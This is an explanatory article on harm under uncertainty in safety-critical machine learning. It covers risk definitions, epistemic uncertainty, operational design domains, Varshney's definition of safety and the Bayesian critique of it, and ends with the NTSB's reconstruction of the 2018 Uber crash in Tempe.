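# Harm from unknown conditions in safety-critical machine learning

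## Harm, risk and missing knowledge in machine learning

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A developer who wants a program to recognise stop signs collects many photographs, labels the ones that contain a stop sign, and lets an algorithm adjust a mathematical function, the model, until its answers mostly match the labels. Companies and public bodies use such models in cars, hospitals and surgical robots, where a wrong answer can injure or kill. Engineers in older fields usually handle such danger by listing what can go wrong and estimating how often each failure will happen and how much harm it will do. With machine learning, parts of the list and many of the estimates are missing. Varshney and Alemzadeh observed in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) that harmful outcomes often occur in operating conditions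 that nobody expected or determined beforehand.

### Training by average loss

The developer starts with *m* examples, each of which pairs an input *x* (a photograph, say) with the correct output *y* (its label). A loss function *L* turns each error of the model *h* into a number. For a model that predicts a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth. Training is then a search for the model with the lowest average loss over the examples:

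$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. It assumes that the average loss over past examples is close to the average loss over future ones, which the laws of large numbers support if both come from the same conditions and there are many examples. Even then, the average over the examples is only an estimate, so the model that scores best in training will normally not be the best one available, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The estimate is usually good enough for common situations, which is a large part of why the method has been so successful.

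A condition that is absent from the training examples doesn't affect the average loss. Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector on 10,000 photographs, all taken in daylight. One candidate model would also find pedestrians at night, and another would miss every one of them. If the two do equally well on the photographs, they have the same average loss, which therefore provides no basis for choosing the safer one. The chosen model's behavior at night then depends on assumptions built into that type of model. Varshney and Alemzadeh, who worked on predicting which IBM employees would resign within six months, give the example of an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, with nobody similar in the data. Any prediction for that person rests on the built-in assumptions alone, and the project sent such rare cases to a human for inspection.

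Collecting more data does not reduce uncertainty about a condition that the data never include. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple construction that has one familiar condition and one absent from training. In the familiar condition, every label is a fair coin flip. In the absent condition, the label is fixed by a hidden switch, which is equally likely to be on or off and has no effect in the familiar condition. A million familiar examples therefore leave the odds for the absent condition's label at exactly 50–50, while a single observation from that condition reveals it. Real cases lie between familiar and absent, and Young shows that *n* examples provide essentially no information about a rare condition unless its share of the data is at least roughly 1/*n*. If a condition makes up one in a million examples, a developer with 10,000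 examples has about a 1% chance of having seen it.

Two more weaknesses are unrelated to absent conditions. First, an average over many cases doesn't show how reliable a prediction is in the single case where an accident could happen. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a patient wants to know how reliable her own test result is, and the test's average reliability is of little use to her. Second, the loss function usually measures how far a prediction is from the truth, regardless of the harm the error causes. It can therefore treat mistaking a plastic bag for a pedestrian as equal to mistaking a pedestrian for a plastic bag, although the second error is more likely to injure someone.

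### Harm, severity and risk

Harm is an unwanted outcome whose effect on people is serious enough to count as a safety matter. A kitchen fire is a harm, while burnt toast is only unwanted. This threshold comes from Varshney and Alemzadeh, who place a spam filter losing an important email below it because any human consequence is delayed and hypothetical. Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, however likely it is. A fall from a roof is more severe than a fall from a kerb, even for a roofer who rarely falls.

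Risk is the expected cost of outcomes, calculated by multiplying the cost of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If thieves take one in every hundred bicycles parked at a station each year, the owner of a 500-euro bicycle parked there runs a risk of 5 euros a year.

Others define risk differently. Machine-learning researchers call the expected loss "risk" even where the loss is an abstract error score. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It doesn't require multiplying the two, so a risk in this sense can exist even if nobody has quantified it. The EU's rules for automated driving, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable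 services and situations.

### Chance and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could in principle reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well give 50–50 odds on both, but a dictionary would tell them that the word means "head", while no book could tell them how the coin will land. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% with little confidence because data are lacking.

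In *Safe Design*, an essay on the ethics of engineering, Hansson (2006) draws a related distinction between decisions with known probabilities, such as bets at a roulette table, and decisions with unknown ones, such as a choice between two dinner parties. Roulette can also involve missing knowledge as well as chance, as in the *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) example of a player who has to choose among several wheels without knowing how each of them works. Hansson thinks known probabilities are rare outside textbooks. An engineer may have a reliable estimate of a component's failure rate from long experience and still not know whether it applies in a new machine.

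The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a person who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance. The same toss can therefore be chance in one analysis and missing knowledge in another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers for attaching several different mathematical quantities to each term. Young's objection probably matters most for safety. "More information could reduce it" is incomplete until someone specifies which information, and uncertainty about a rare condition can remain after any amount of ordinary operation.

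### The conditions in which a system runs

An operating regime is a set of conditions under which a system runs, including its surroundings, users and workload. A ferry on a calm weekday is in a different regime from the same ferry in a gale on the first night of the holidays. The operational design domain is narrower and covers only the conditions for which the developer claims to have built the system. The idea began with automated cars. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers must describe the domain by its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave notice of a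 separate draft, UN Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

Some design domains are easy to specify. For a railway inspection system in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts set limits on image brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the inspected part may be out of place (5 millimetres). The conditions on a city street are much harder to list. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers often choose machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the operating conditions in full. Experts traditionally define the design domain by hand, early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it from data instead,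 which would reduce guesswork, though any gaps in the data would presumably remain in the resulting domain.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a baker in a university town who learned in term time how many rolls to bake will bake too many in August, when the students are away. In the IBM project, some employees had contracts that tied them to IBM for a fixed period after it bought their company. In the past records, those clauses predicted who would stay, but they would not do so in future.

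An out-of-distribution input is a single input that is unlike the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market, which is also outside the car's design domain. The design domain and the training data may not cover the same conditions. If a developer declares a car fit for winter roads but has photographed signs only in summer, a European sign half covered in snow is within the design domain but unlike the training examples. The British standards body BSI (2023) calls the area where a vehicle will actually run its "target operational domain" and notes that this may include conditions outside the design domain.

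### Three kinds of ignorance

If an engineer has listed everything that could go wrong, and event *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and causes harm *c<sub>i</sub>*, the risk is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>* over all the events. In practice, an engineer may not know the probabilities, the harms, or every event that belongs on the list.

A known event, such as a steel part breaking under an extreme load, may have an unknown probability. Hansson explains that test data on materials are often not enough to distinguish between two standard probability curves. The curves nearly agree for ordinary values but differ greatly at the extremes, where parts break.

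A known event may also have an unknown severity. Surgeons know that a robot's instrument can malfunction during surgery. Varshney and Alemzadeh, who drew on 14 years of adverse-event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, describe incidents that interrupted procedures or caused minor injuries. These incidents often arose from a mixture of instrument faults, the surgeon's actions and the patient's medical history. A hospital could know how often instruments fail and still have little idea how badly the next failure will harm the patient.

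Some events are missing from the calculation because nobody has listed them. This is worse than a missing probability, which leaves a visible blank, because the total still looks complete. Hansson mentions that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. A designer who calculates the benefit of new brakes from old driving habits misses this effect, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the omission. Regulation has the same problem. The EU's automated-driving rules define critical scenarios partly by "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence" and require manufacturers to document which critical scenarios they selected, but manufacturers can only document conditions that somebody has already thought of.

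Hansson's best-known example is the Titanic. Its hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, so people believed it was unsinkable and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. He then imagines a modern ship that, according to a convincing calculation, has almost no chance of sinking, and whose lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save. He argues that a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The argument seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't establish how much to spend on lifeboats when the same money could save lives elsewhere.

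### A common error and a rare accident

Suppose a system makes a common error with probability 0.05 per use, and each error causes 1 unit of harm. The expected harm from this error is 0.05 units per use. The system can also cause a rare accident that does 1,000 units of harm, with a probability per use somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected harm from the accident is therefore between 0.001 and 1 unit per use, or from one-fiftieth to twenty times that of the common error. The two are equal if the accident happens once in 20,000 uses.

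Suppose the developer has a record of 1,000 uses without an accident. Such a record is nearly certain if the true probability of an accident is one in a million per use, but it still occurs about 37% of the time if the probability is one in a thousand. The developer therefore cannot tell from the record which problem matters more. Being 95% confident that the accident is the smaller problem would take about 60,000 uses without an accident, all under the conditions in which the system will run.

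Training on the 1,000 records can increase expected harm. A change that cuts the common errors from 50 to 40 lowers the average loss, so the training procedure will favour it, and it reduces expected harm by 0.01 units per use. If the same change raises the probability of the accident by two in 100,000, it also adds 0.02 units per use, for a net increase. The records will almost certainly contain no evidence of the added risk.

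Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, and they would assign a probability distribution to the whole range. The accident's expected loss is about 0.5 if every value in the range is equally likely, and about 0.14 if every order of magnitude is. Taking the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale as a best guess gives 0.03, which again puts the accident below the common error. Someone who must decide at once has to pick one of these figures, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter in that case. But a developer can often postpone the decision or collect data from the missing conditions, and then it matters a good deal whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance.

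The figure of 1,000 units was also an assumption. If the true cost could be anything from 100 to 10,000, the accident's expected cost lies between 0.0001 and 10, and somebody still has to decide what a unit represents in injuries or deaths. Eight cases, from a proposed definition of safety to the thresholds that developers set for advanced AI models, bear on three questions: how harm arises in conditions that the designers did not foresee, how anyone can write a safety requirement when probability and severity are both uncertain, and how a society decides which outcomes count as harmful and what cost to assign them.

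## The proposal to define safety as less risk and less uncertainty

In 2006, Hansson rejected defining safety as the opposite of risk because the definition doesn't fit what good engineers do. Engineers who use probabilistic risk analysis assign a probability and a severity to every failure they can list, and on this definition the safest design is the one with the lowest total expected harm. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Engineers add this reserve partly because their theory of how bridges fail may be wrong, and an error in the theory would also make the risk calculation wrong.

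### From bridges to machine learning

Numerical safety factors go back to the nineteenth century. In the 1860s the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Hansson lists five sources of failure that engineers want such a factor to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of the failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. An engineer with enough measurements can use probabilities to describe the variation in loads and materials. But an imperfect theory or an unknown way of failing is a gap in the engineer's knowledge, and more test data on steel will not show how often such gaps occur.

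Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them under four headings: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They found that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain important aspects of these methods. The thesis *Safety and decision-making* goes further and holds that any adequate concept of safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

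Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, brought the idea into machine learning, which had no general definition of safety: "Safety is the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events." Varshney and Alemzadeh kept this wording almost unchanged and specified that a developer only has to lower the risk when errors are too mild to count as harm, but has to lower both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty when they are severe enough.

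Reducing uncertainty doesn't by itself make anyone safer. An inspector who discovers that a bridge will certainly collapse has reduced the uncertainty, but the bridge is as dangerous as before. Hansson accepts that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal about knowledge, but says that it is useful when someone has to choose between options. Suppose a familiar pump causes between 2 and 4 units of harm a year and a novel one between 1 and 20. Choosing the familiar pump keeps the risk within narrower bounds. But the definition doesn't specify how to weigh less risk against less uncertainty. If the engineers' best estimate for the novel pump is 1.5 units, it has the lower estimated risk but the higher uncertainty, so the aim of minimising both doesn't determine which pump to buy.

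### Why a low average loss is not enough

Empirical risk minimisation deals only with risk, and Varshney and Alemzadeh give three reasons why this is not enough. One is that the training data may come from the wrong distribution. Developers can sometimes correct for this. For example, if they know that a third of all driving happens at night but only a tenth of their photographs show night scenes, they can give those photographs more weight. To do this, they need to know the conditions in which the system will be used, which is sometimes impossible.

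Even data from the right distribution can leave regions of the input space empty, such as the region around the IBM employee who had gone 17 years without a promotion. Structural risk minimisation, a standard refinement of empirical risk minimisation, penalises complicated models so that they don't memorise a small sample. This makes the estimate of average loss more trustworthy, but a simple model's predictions in an empty region still rest on assumptions.

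The remaining reason is that some models are used only a few times. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 1% of patients. Over a million patients, its error rate will almost certainly be between 0.97% and 1.03%. A clinic that uses the model for ten patients has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors and a 10% chance of seeing at least one, which would be an error rate of 10% or more. Varshney concludes that when a model serves only a handful of patients, its largest error matters more than its average error.

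This is the weakest of the three. Chance mostly determines which ten patients walk in, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, although Varshney counts it as epistemic. The clinic's expected number of errors is also what the 1% figure implies. A preference for limiting the largest error may be reasonable, but it is an aversion to bad luck that a developer who knew the probabilities perfectly could share.

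Varshney also sorted applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where errors are harmful, the data are often unrepresentative and few predictions are made. Type B includes video compression and choosing a news story for a web page, where errors are trivial and data are plentiful. He found that severe harm and high uncertainty go together, though he granted that there is no reason in advance why they should. Driver-assistance software is an important exception, because it can run in a million cars, collect enormous amounts of data and still kill someone in a condition that those data barely include.

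### The four strategies

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. Filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen removes the hazard of flammable gas, whereas guarding against sparks only controls it. In machine learning, the hazard is often a pattern in the data that will not hold in use. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that a person can read, and inputs that cause the outcome instead of merely correlating with it. The team on IBM's resignation project discovered the misleading contract clauses because its model was a set of readable rules. Explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't qualify as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses to make predictions. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that a readable model is safer, even though it may be less accurate on ordinary test data. That is plausible as long as the reader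 knows what to look for, since a person can use the rules to work out what the model would do in a condition missing from the data only after thinking of that condition.

Safety reserves include the engineer's safety factor, which is a multiplier, and the safety margin, which is an added amount, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. The next subsection gives the two formulas for the machine-learning versions. Varshney also treats a fairness rule as a reserve, since it limits the ratio of a protected group's risk of harm to everyone else's. His 2016 paper set a minimum of 4/5 for this ratio, which would allow any amount of extra harm to the protected group. His later paper with Alemzadeh sets a maximum of 5/4, which limits the extra harm, as he intended.

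A system with safe fail stays safe when it cannot do its task. For example, a fuse melts and stops the current, and a train stops when its driver lets go of the dead man's handle. The machine-learning version is the reject option, in which the model gives no answer and a person decides the case. Developers commonly let the model answer only when a case is far from the decision boundary, the line along which the model rates two answers as equally likely.

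Suppose a model has to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms by the width of the cap, and every training example is between 2 and 10 centimetres wide. The narrow ones are mostly poisonous and the wide ones mostly edible, so training puts the boundary at 6 centimetres. For a cap of *w* centimetres, the model gives the probability that the mushroom is edible as

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-6)}}$$

At 6.5 centimetres the result is 62%, and the model rightly passes the mushroom to an expert, since both kinds were common at that width. At 30 centimetres the result is above 99.999999%, although no training example was even half that size. Distance from the boundary indicates confidence only where there are plenty of examples on both sides. In a region without examples it mainly reflects the shape of the formula, so Varshney and Alemzadeh advise against using it there and would send every rare combination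 of features to a person, whatever its score. Experiments are needed to show whether software can recognise such cases reliably. When a system has to act within milliseconds, a person has no time to look, and the only option left is to stop in an orderly way. Stopping isn't obviously safe, for example when a car is in the fast lane of a motorway.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the machine's main function, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include software that guides inexperienced users in choosing training data and setting up tests, and publishing code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards. Publishing the code alone is not enough, because a machine-learning system's behaviour depends at least as much on the data.

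Hansson's 2006 list also included chains of independent barriers. For example, Swedish engineers plan to put nuclear waste in a copper canister, surround it with clay and bury both in deep rock, so that the clay may hold the waste if the copper fails for a reason nobody foresaw. Möller and Hansson have no separate heading for barriers, and Varshney and Alemzadeh give no separate machine-learning version. Such a version may be hard to build because the barriers have to fail independently, and two models trained on the same photographs both lack information about whatever the photographs omit.

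### Two formulas for a safety reserve

Let *θ* stand for what the developer doesn't know, such as the regime in which the system will run. *R(h,θ)* is the risk of model *h* in that regime, and *R\*(θ)* is the lowest risk that any model could reach if the developer knew *θ* beforehand. Varshney's two reserves are then a ratio and a difference:

$$\min_{h}\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{h}\max_{\theta}\left(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\right)$$

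For each model, the developer finds the regime in which it compares worst with the best attainable risk, and then picks the model whose worst comparison is mildest. Decision theorists call the difference regret. Take two models and two regimes, with risk in units of harm per use:

| | Familiar regime | Unfamiliar regime | Largest ratio | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 1 | 5 | | |
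| Model A | 1 | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Model B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Model A has the lowest attainable risk in familiar conditions but four times the lowest attainable risk in unfamiliar ones. Model B is slightly worse than the best attainable in both. Model B is better under either formula.

Minimizing expected harm can lead to the opposite choice. If the unfamiliar regime has probability *p*, the expected harm per use is 1 + 19*p* units for model A and 2 + 4*p* for model B, so A is less harmful whenever *p* is below 1/15, or about 6.7%. At a probability of 1%, the expected harm is 1.19 units for A and 2.04 for B, so a developer who follows the formulas and chooses B accepts about 70% more expected harm in exchange for protection in rare conditions. At 30%, the expected harm is 6.7 units for A and only 3.2 for B. The formulas favor B in both cases because they don't include *p*. This makes them attractive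 when *p* is unknown, but it also means they ignore relevant information when *p* is known.

The formulas can also rank models differently. With the same best attainable risks, a model whose risks are 3 and 5 has a largest regret of 2 and a largest ratio of 3, while a model whose risks are 1 and 9 has a largest regret of 4 and a largest ratio of 1.8. The first model is better by regret and the second by ratio. If the units are injuries, regret seems the better measure, because an injury is as bad in one regime as in another.

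Neither formula is quite a safety factor in the engineering sense, where a bridge with a factor of 2 will stand under twice the expected load. A low ratio means only that a model's risk is close to the lowest any model could achieve, which may still be very high. If the lowest attainable risk in thick fog is 50 units, a car with a risk of 55 has an excellent ratio of 1.1 but is still too dangerous to drive.

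### The claim that probability covers all uncertainty

Varshney and Alemzadeh mention that some decision theorists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty, but they keep it. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney also said that a Bayesian might see no difference, but he didn't discuss the objection further. It needs a fuller answer. If it is correct, the uncertainty half of the definition is redundant, because a properly calculated risk would already include everything the developer doesn't know.

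For a Bayesian, a probability is a person's degree of belief. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) measures belief by comparison with an urn of 100 balls, some of them red. The person judges whether a certain car is more likely to meet a wildfire this year than a random draw is to produce a red ball, then adjusts the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely. If that takes seven red balls, the person's probability for the wildfire is 7%. Proportions of balls obey the rules of probability, so beliefs measured this way must obey them too. The comparison may be hard to make, but Lindley doesn't see this as an objection, because a quantity can exist even when people don't know how to measure it, as the moon's distance from the earth does.

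He supports this with an argument about betting. Someone who thinks rain and no rain each have a probability of 40% should be willing to sell two tickets for 40 euros each, one that pays 100 euros if it rains and one that pays 100 euros if it doesn't. A buyer of both pays 80 euros and is certain to collect 100, so the seller is certain to lose 20. Only beliefs that obey the rules of probability rule out such a guaranteed loss. Ramsey in 1926 and Savage in 1954 derived the same rules from assumptions about sensible choice, proving that anyone who satisfies those assumptions must treat uncertainty as probability. If each consequence is given a numerical value, or utility, the best decision is the one with the highest expected utility. Lindley considers this the only relevant criterion, which excludes both reserve formulas.

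Alternatives to expressing uncertainty as a single probability are about a century old. The timeline in *Uncertainty measures* (2021) starts with Keynes's interval probabilities of 1921 and includes Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence (1967 and 1976). In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), Lindley challenged supporters of such methods to produce anything that probability couldn't do better. He praised a critique by Walley, whose 1991 system gives each event an upper and a lower probability, but replied that he had never seen a case where one number was inadequate and two would help.

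The betting argument is weaker against Walley than against someone who assigns single probabilities that don't add up. A person with a lower probability of 30% and an upper one of 50% might buy the rain ticket for less than 30 euros, sell it for more than 50, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can arrange a set of trades that guarantees this person a loss. The argument therefore assumes that a rational person must name one price at which they would either buy or sell. It is reasonable to demand this of a developer who must release or withhold a product today, but much less reasonable if the developer can wait.

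A Bayesian can be cautious without a worst-case rule. Suppose the developer in the example is 90% sure that the unfamiliar regime makes up 1% of use, but sees a 10% chance that it makes up 60%. The average is 6.9%, just above 1/15, so model B has the lower expected cost even though the developer thinks the regime is probably rare. A Bayesian can also explain why reducing uncertainty is valuable. When the regime has a probability of exactly 1/15, models A and B both have an expected cost of about 2.27 units. With a perfect detector that identified the regime before each use, the developer could run A in familiar conditions and B in unfamiliar ones, which would lower the expected cost to 1.33. Information is therefore worth up to 0.93 units per use in this example, and showing this doesn't require a separate term for uncertainty in the definition of safety.

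Although the two sides reach different conclusions, neither believes that engineers are simply given the right probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, says that when people decide on "known" probabilities, they have chosen to simplify the problem. Lindley says that it is a mistake to speak of *the* probability of anything, because there is only yours or mine. He also limits his argument to one decision-maker or a group with a common purpose, and says that it doesn't cover parties whose purposes differ. This limit matters for public safety because a car manufacturer and the people crossing the road in front of its cars don't share a common purpose.

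### The lifeboats and the error in the calculation

Hansson's case for fitting lifeboats to a supposedly unsinkable ship rests on the possibility that the calculation is wrong. He doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for its own error. The Bayesian reply is that the person who uses it can. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has to include the chance that it isn't:

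$$P(\text{sinks}) = P(\text{sinks}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{sinks}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Suppose the lifeboats cost 4 million dollars and would save 2,000 people, and the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a million over the ship's life. The cost per expected life saved is then 2 billion dollars, and the lifeboats look far too expensive. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of roughly one in 10 to one in 100 that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is in error. That assessment put the chance of disaster extremely low. If the ship's analysis also has a one in 10 chance of being in error, and a ship with a flawed analysis has a one in 100 chance of sinking, the cost per expected life saved falls to about 2 million dollars. The lifeboats are worth fitting at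 that cost by ordinary standards, and the calculation uses only probability theory.

This reply refutes the claim that only a non-probabilistic idea of safety can justify the lifeboats, but it doesn't remove Hansson's doubt about accuracy. If the chance of a flaw is one in 100, the cost per life is about 20 million dollars. If a ship with a flawed analysis also has only a one in 10,000 chance of sinking, the cost is about 1 billion. The answer depends largely on these two probabilities, which are both guesses. The engineers' careful estimate of one in a million hardly affects the results of 2 and 20 million.

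Lindley gives an example of what goes wrong when people leave such guesses out. Physicists have repeatedly measured the gravitational constant and published a margin of error each time, and newer estimates usually fall outside the older margins. The margins reflected the scatter of the measurements and ignored the possibility that all the measurements were off in the same direction. Lindley would have physicists assign a probability distribution to that shared error. The record of past measurements helps them choose one, but a developer of a new kind of machine has no such record.

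### Which worst cases are on the list

The result of a worst-case rule depends on which cases somebody has listed, as the example with models A and B shows. If nobody lists the unfamiliar regime, A has a ratio of 1 and a regret of 0, and it wins. Suppose that regime is put back and a third regime, thick wildfire smoke, is added, in which the best attainable risk is 8, A has a risk of 10 and B has a risk of 40. B's largest ratio rises to 5 and its largest regret to 32, while A's remain at 4 and 15, so A wins again. Adding the smoke reverses the result of both formulas however improbable the smoke is. If it occurs in one use in a million, it raises B's expected risk relative to A's by only 30 millionths of a unit.

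The result depends on the list of models as well as the list of regimes. Suppose model C is added to the original two-regime example, with a risk of 0.1 in the familiar regime and 200 in the unfamiliar one. Nobody would want to deploy C, but it lowers the best attainable risk in the familiar regime from 1 to 0.1. The largest ratio is now 10 for A, 20 for B and 40 for C, so adding C changes the ratio formula's choice from B to A. The largest regret is still lower for B, at 1.9 against 15 for A.

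Bayesian choices also depend on how the possibilities are listed. Someone who knows nothing about the two regimes might give each a probability of one half, and would then choose B. If a colleague divides the familiar regime into fifteen types of road and gives all sixteen entries equal probability, the unfamiliar regime has a probability of only 1/16, and the colleague would choose A. Worst-case rules avoid this problem if the risks are the same on all fifteen types of road. Lindley accepts that equal probabilities lead to nonsense. He shows that a person who claims total ignorance about a positive whole number can prove that it is even with probability 1/3 or 2/3, depending on how they group the numbers. His remedy is to deny that anyone is ever so ignorant about a real quantity and to ask people what they know about it.

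Leaving an event off the list in effect gives it a probability of zero, and Lindley suggests in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable. He also repeats Savage's advice that a model should be as big as an elephant, but concedes that one model of everything is impractical. A careful Bayesian could set aside 2% for "something else", but to choose between A and B, she would also have to estimate how each performs in a situation she can't describe. Omissions therefore damage Bayesian and worst-case rules about equally. A list that is too long does more harm to worst-case rules, because a far-fetched entry can decide the outcome, whereas a Bayesian would give it very little weight.

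### The definition in recent work

By 2025, researchers had given "AI safety" several other meanings. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses definitions that prioritize catastrophic or existential harm. Varshney's threshold for harm is much lower, and a wrong diagnosis for a single patient can exceed it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites his 2016 paper, along with works on the safety of aircraft, medicines and the internet.

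*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. Under this definition, the system has to withstand uncertainty, but nobody has to reduce it. This arguably describes the engineering tradition better than Varshney's wording does. Lifeboats don't help the crew predict whether the ship will sink, and a thicker beam doesn't improve engineers' understanding of how bridges behave. Such measures reduce uncertainty only in Hansson's sense of keeping the possible harm within narrower bounds.

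*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) is closer to Varshney's aim of reducing uncertainty. It expects epistemic uncertainty about advanced AI to persist, because there is little historical data and attempts to understand how the models work have had limited success so far. This makes inherently safe design harder, since it needs models that people can interpret. The paper recommends that analysts construct scenarios that trace the path from a hazard to a harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each. This would turn some of the uncertainty into calculated risk, but it would cover only the scenarios that analysts think of, and its accuracy would depend on their estimates.

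Young's proof about absent conditions raises another problem. An instruction to minimise uncertainty doesn't specify which conditions matter, so a developer could follow it by collecting more daylight photographs and still learn nothing about conditions at night.

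## Automated cars in situations their software was not built for

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By then, Uber's test cars had driven one 11-mile loop through the city about 50,000 times. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

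The car was inside its operational design domain. It was driving a mapped route on a dry, lit road, within Uber's 45 mph speed limit, and Uber allowed testing at night. The woman was crossing about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk, which the NTSB found violated Arizona law.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on the label. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path.

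| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None (speed 44 mph) |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
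| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds a warning and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The radar detected the woman in plenty of time. Her successive positions formed a line leading into the car's lane, but each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, and it could not work out her direction from the single position that remained. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, it assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software never predicted that she would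 be in front of the car.

The software also did not properly account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but it assigned no explicit goal to one elsewhere. The NTSB's report is not quite consistent about the effect of this. One passage attributes the failure to label her as a pedestrian to a design that left out jaywalkers, while according to another, the software might still have predicted a crossing from her speed, even without an explicit goal, if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout.

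Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could react, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. After the second had passed, the car braked hard only if it could prevent the collision without exceeding those limits. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

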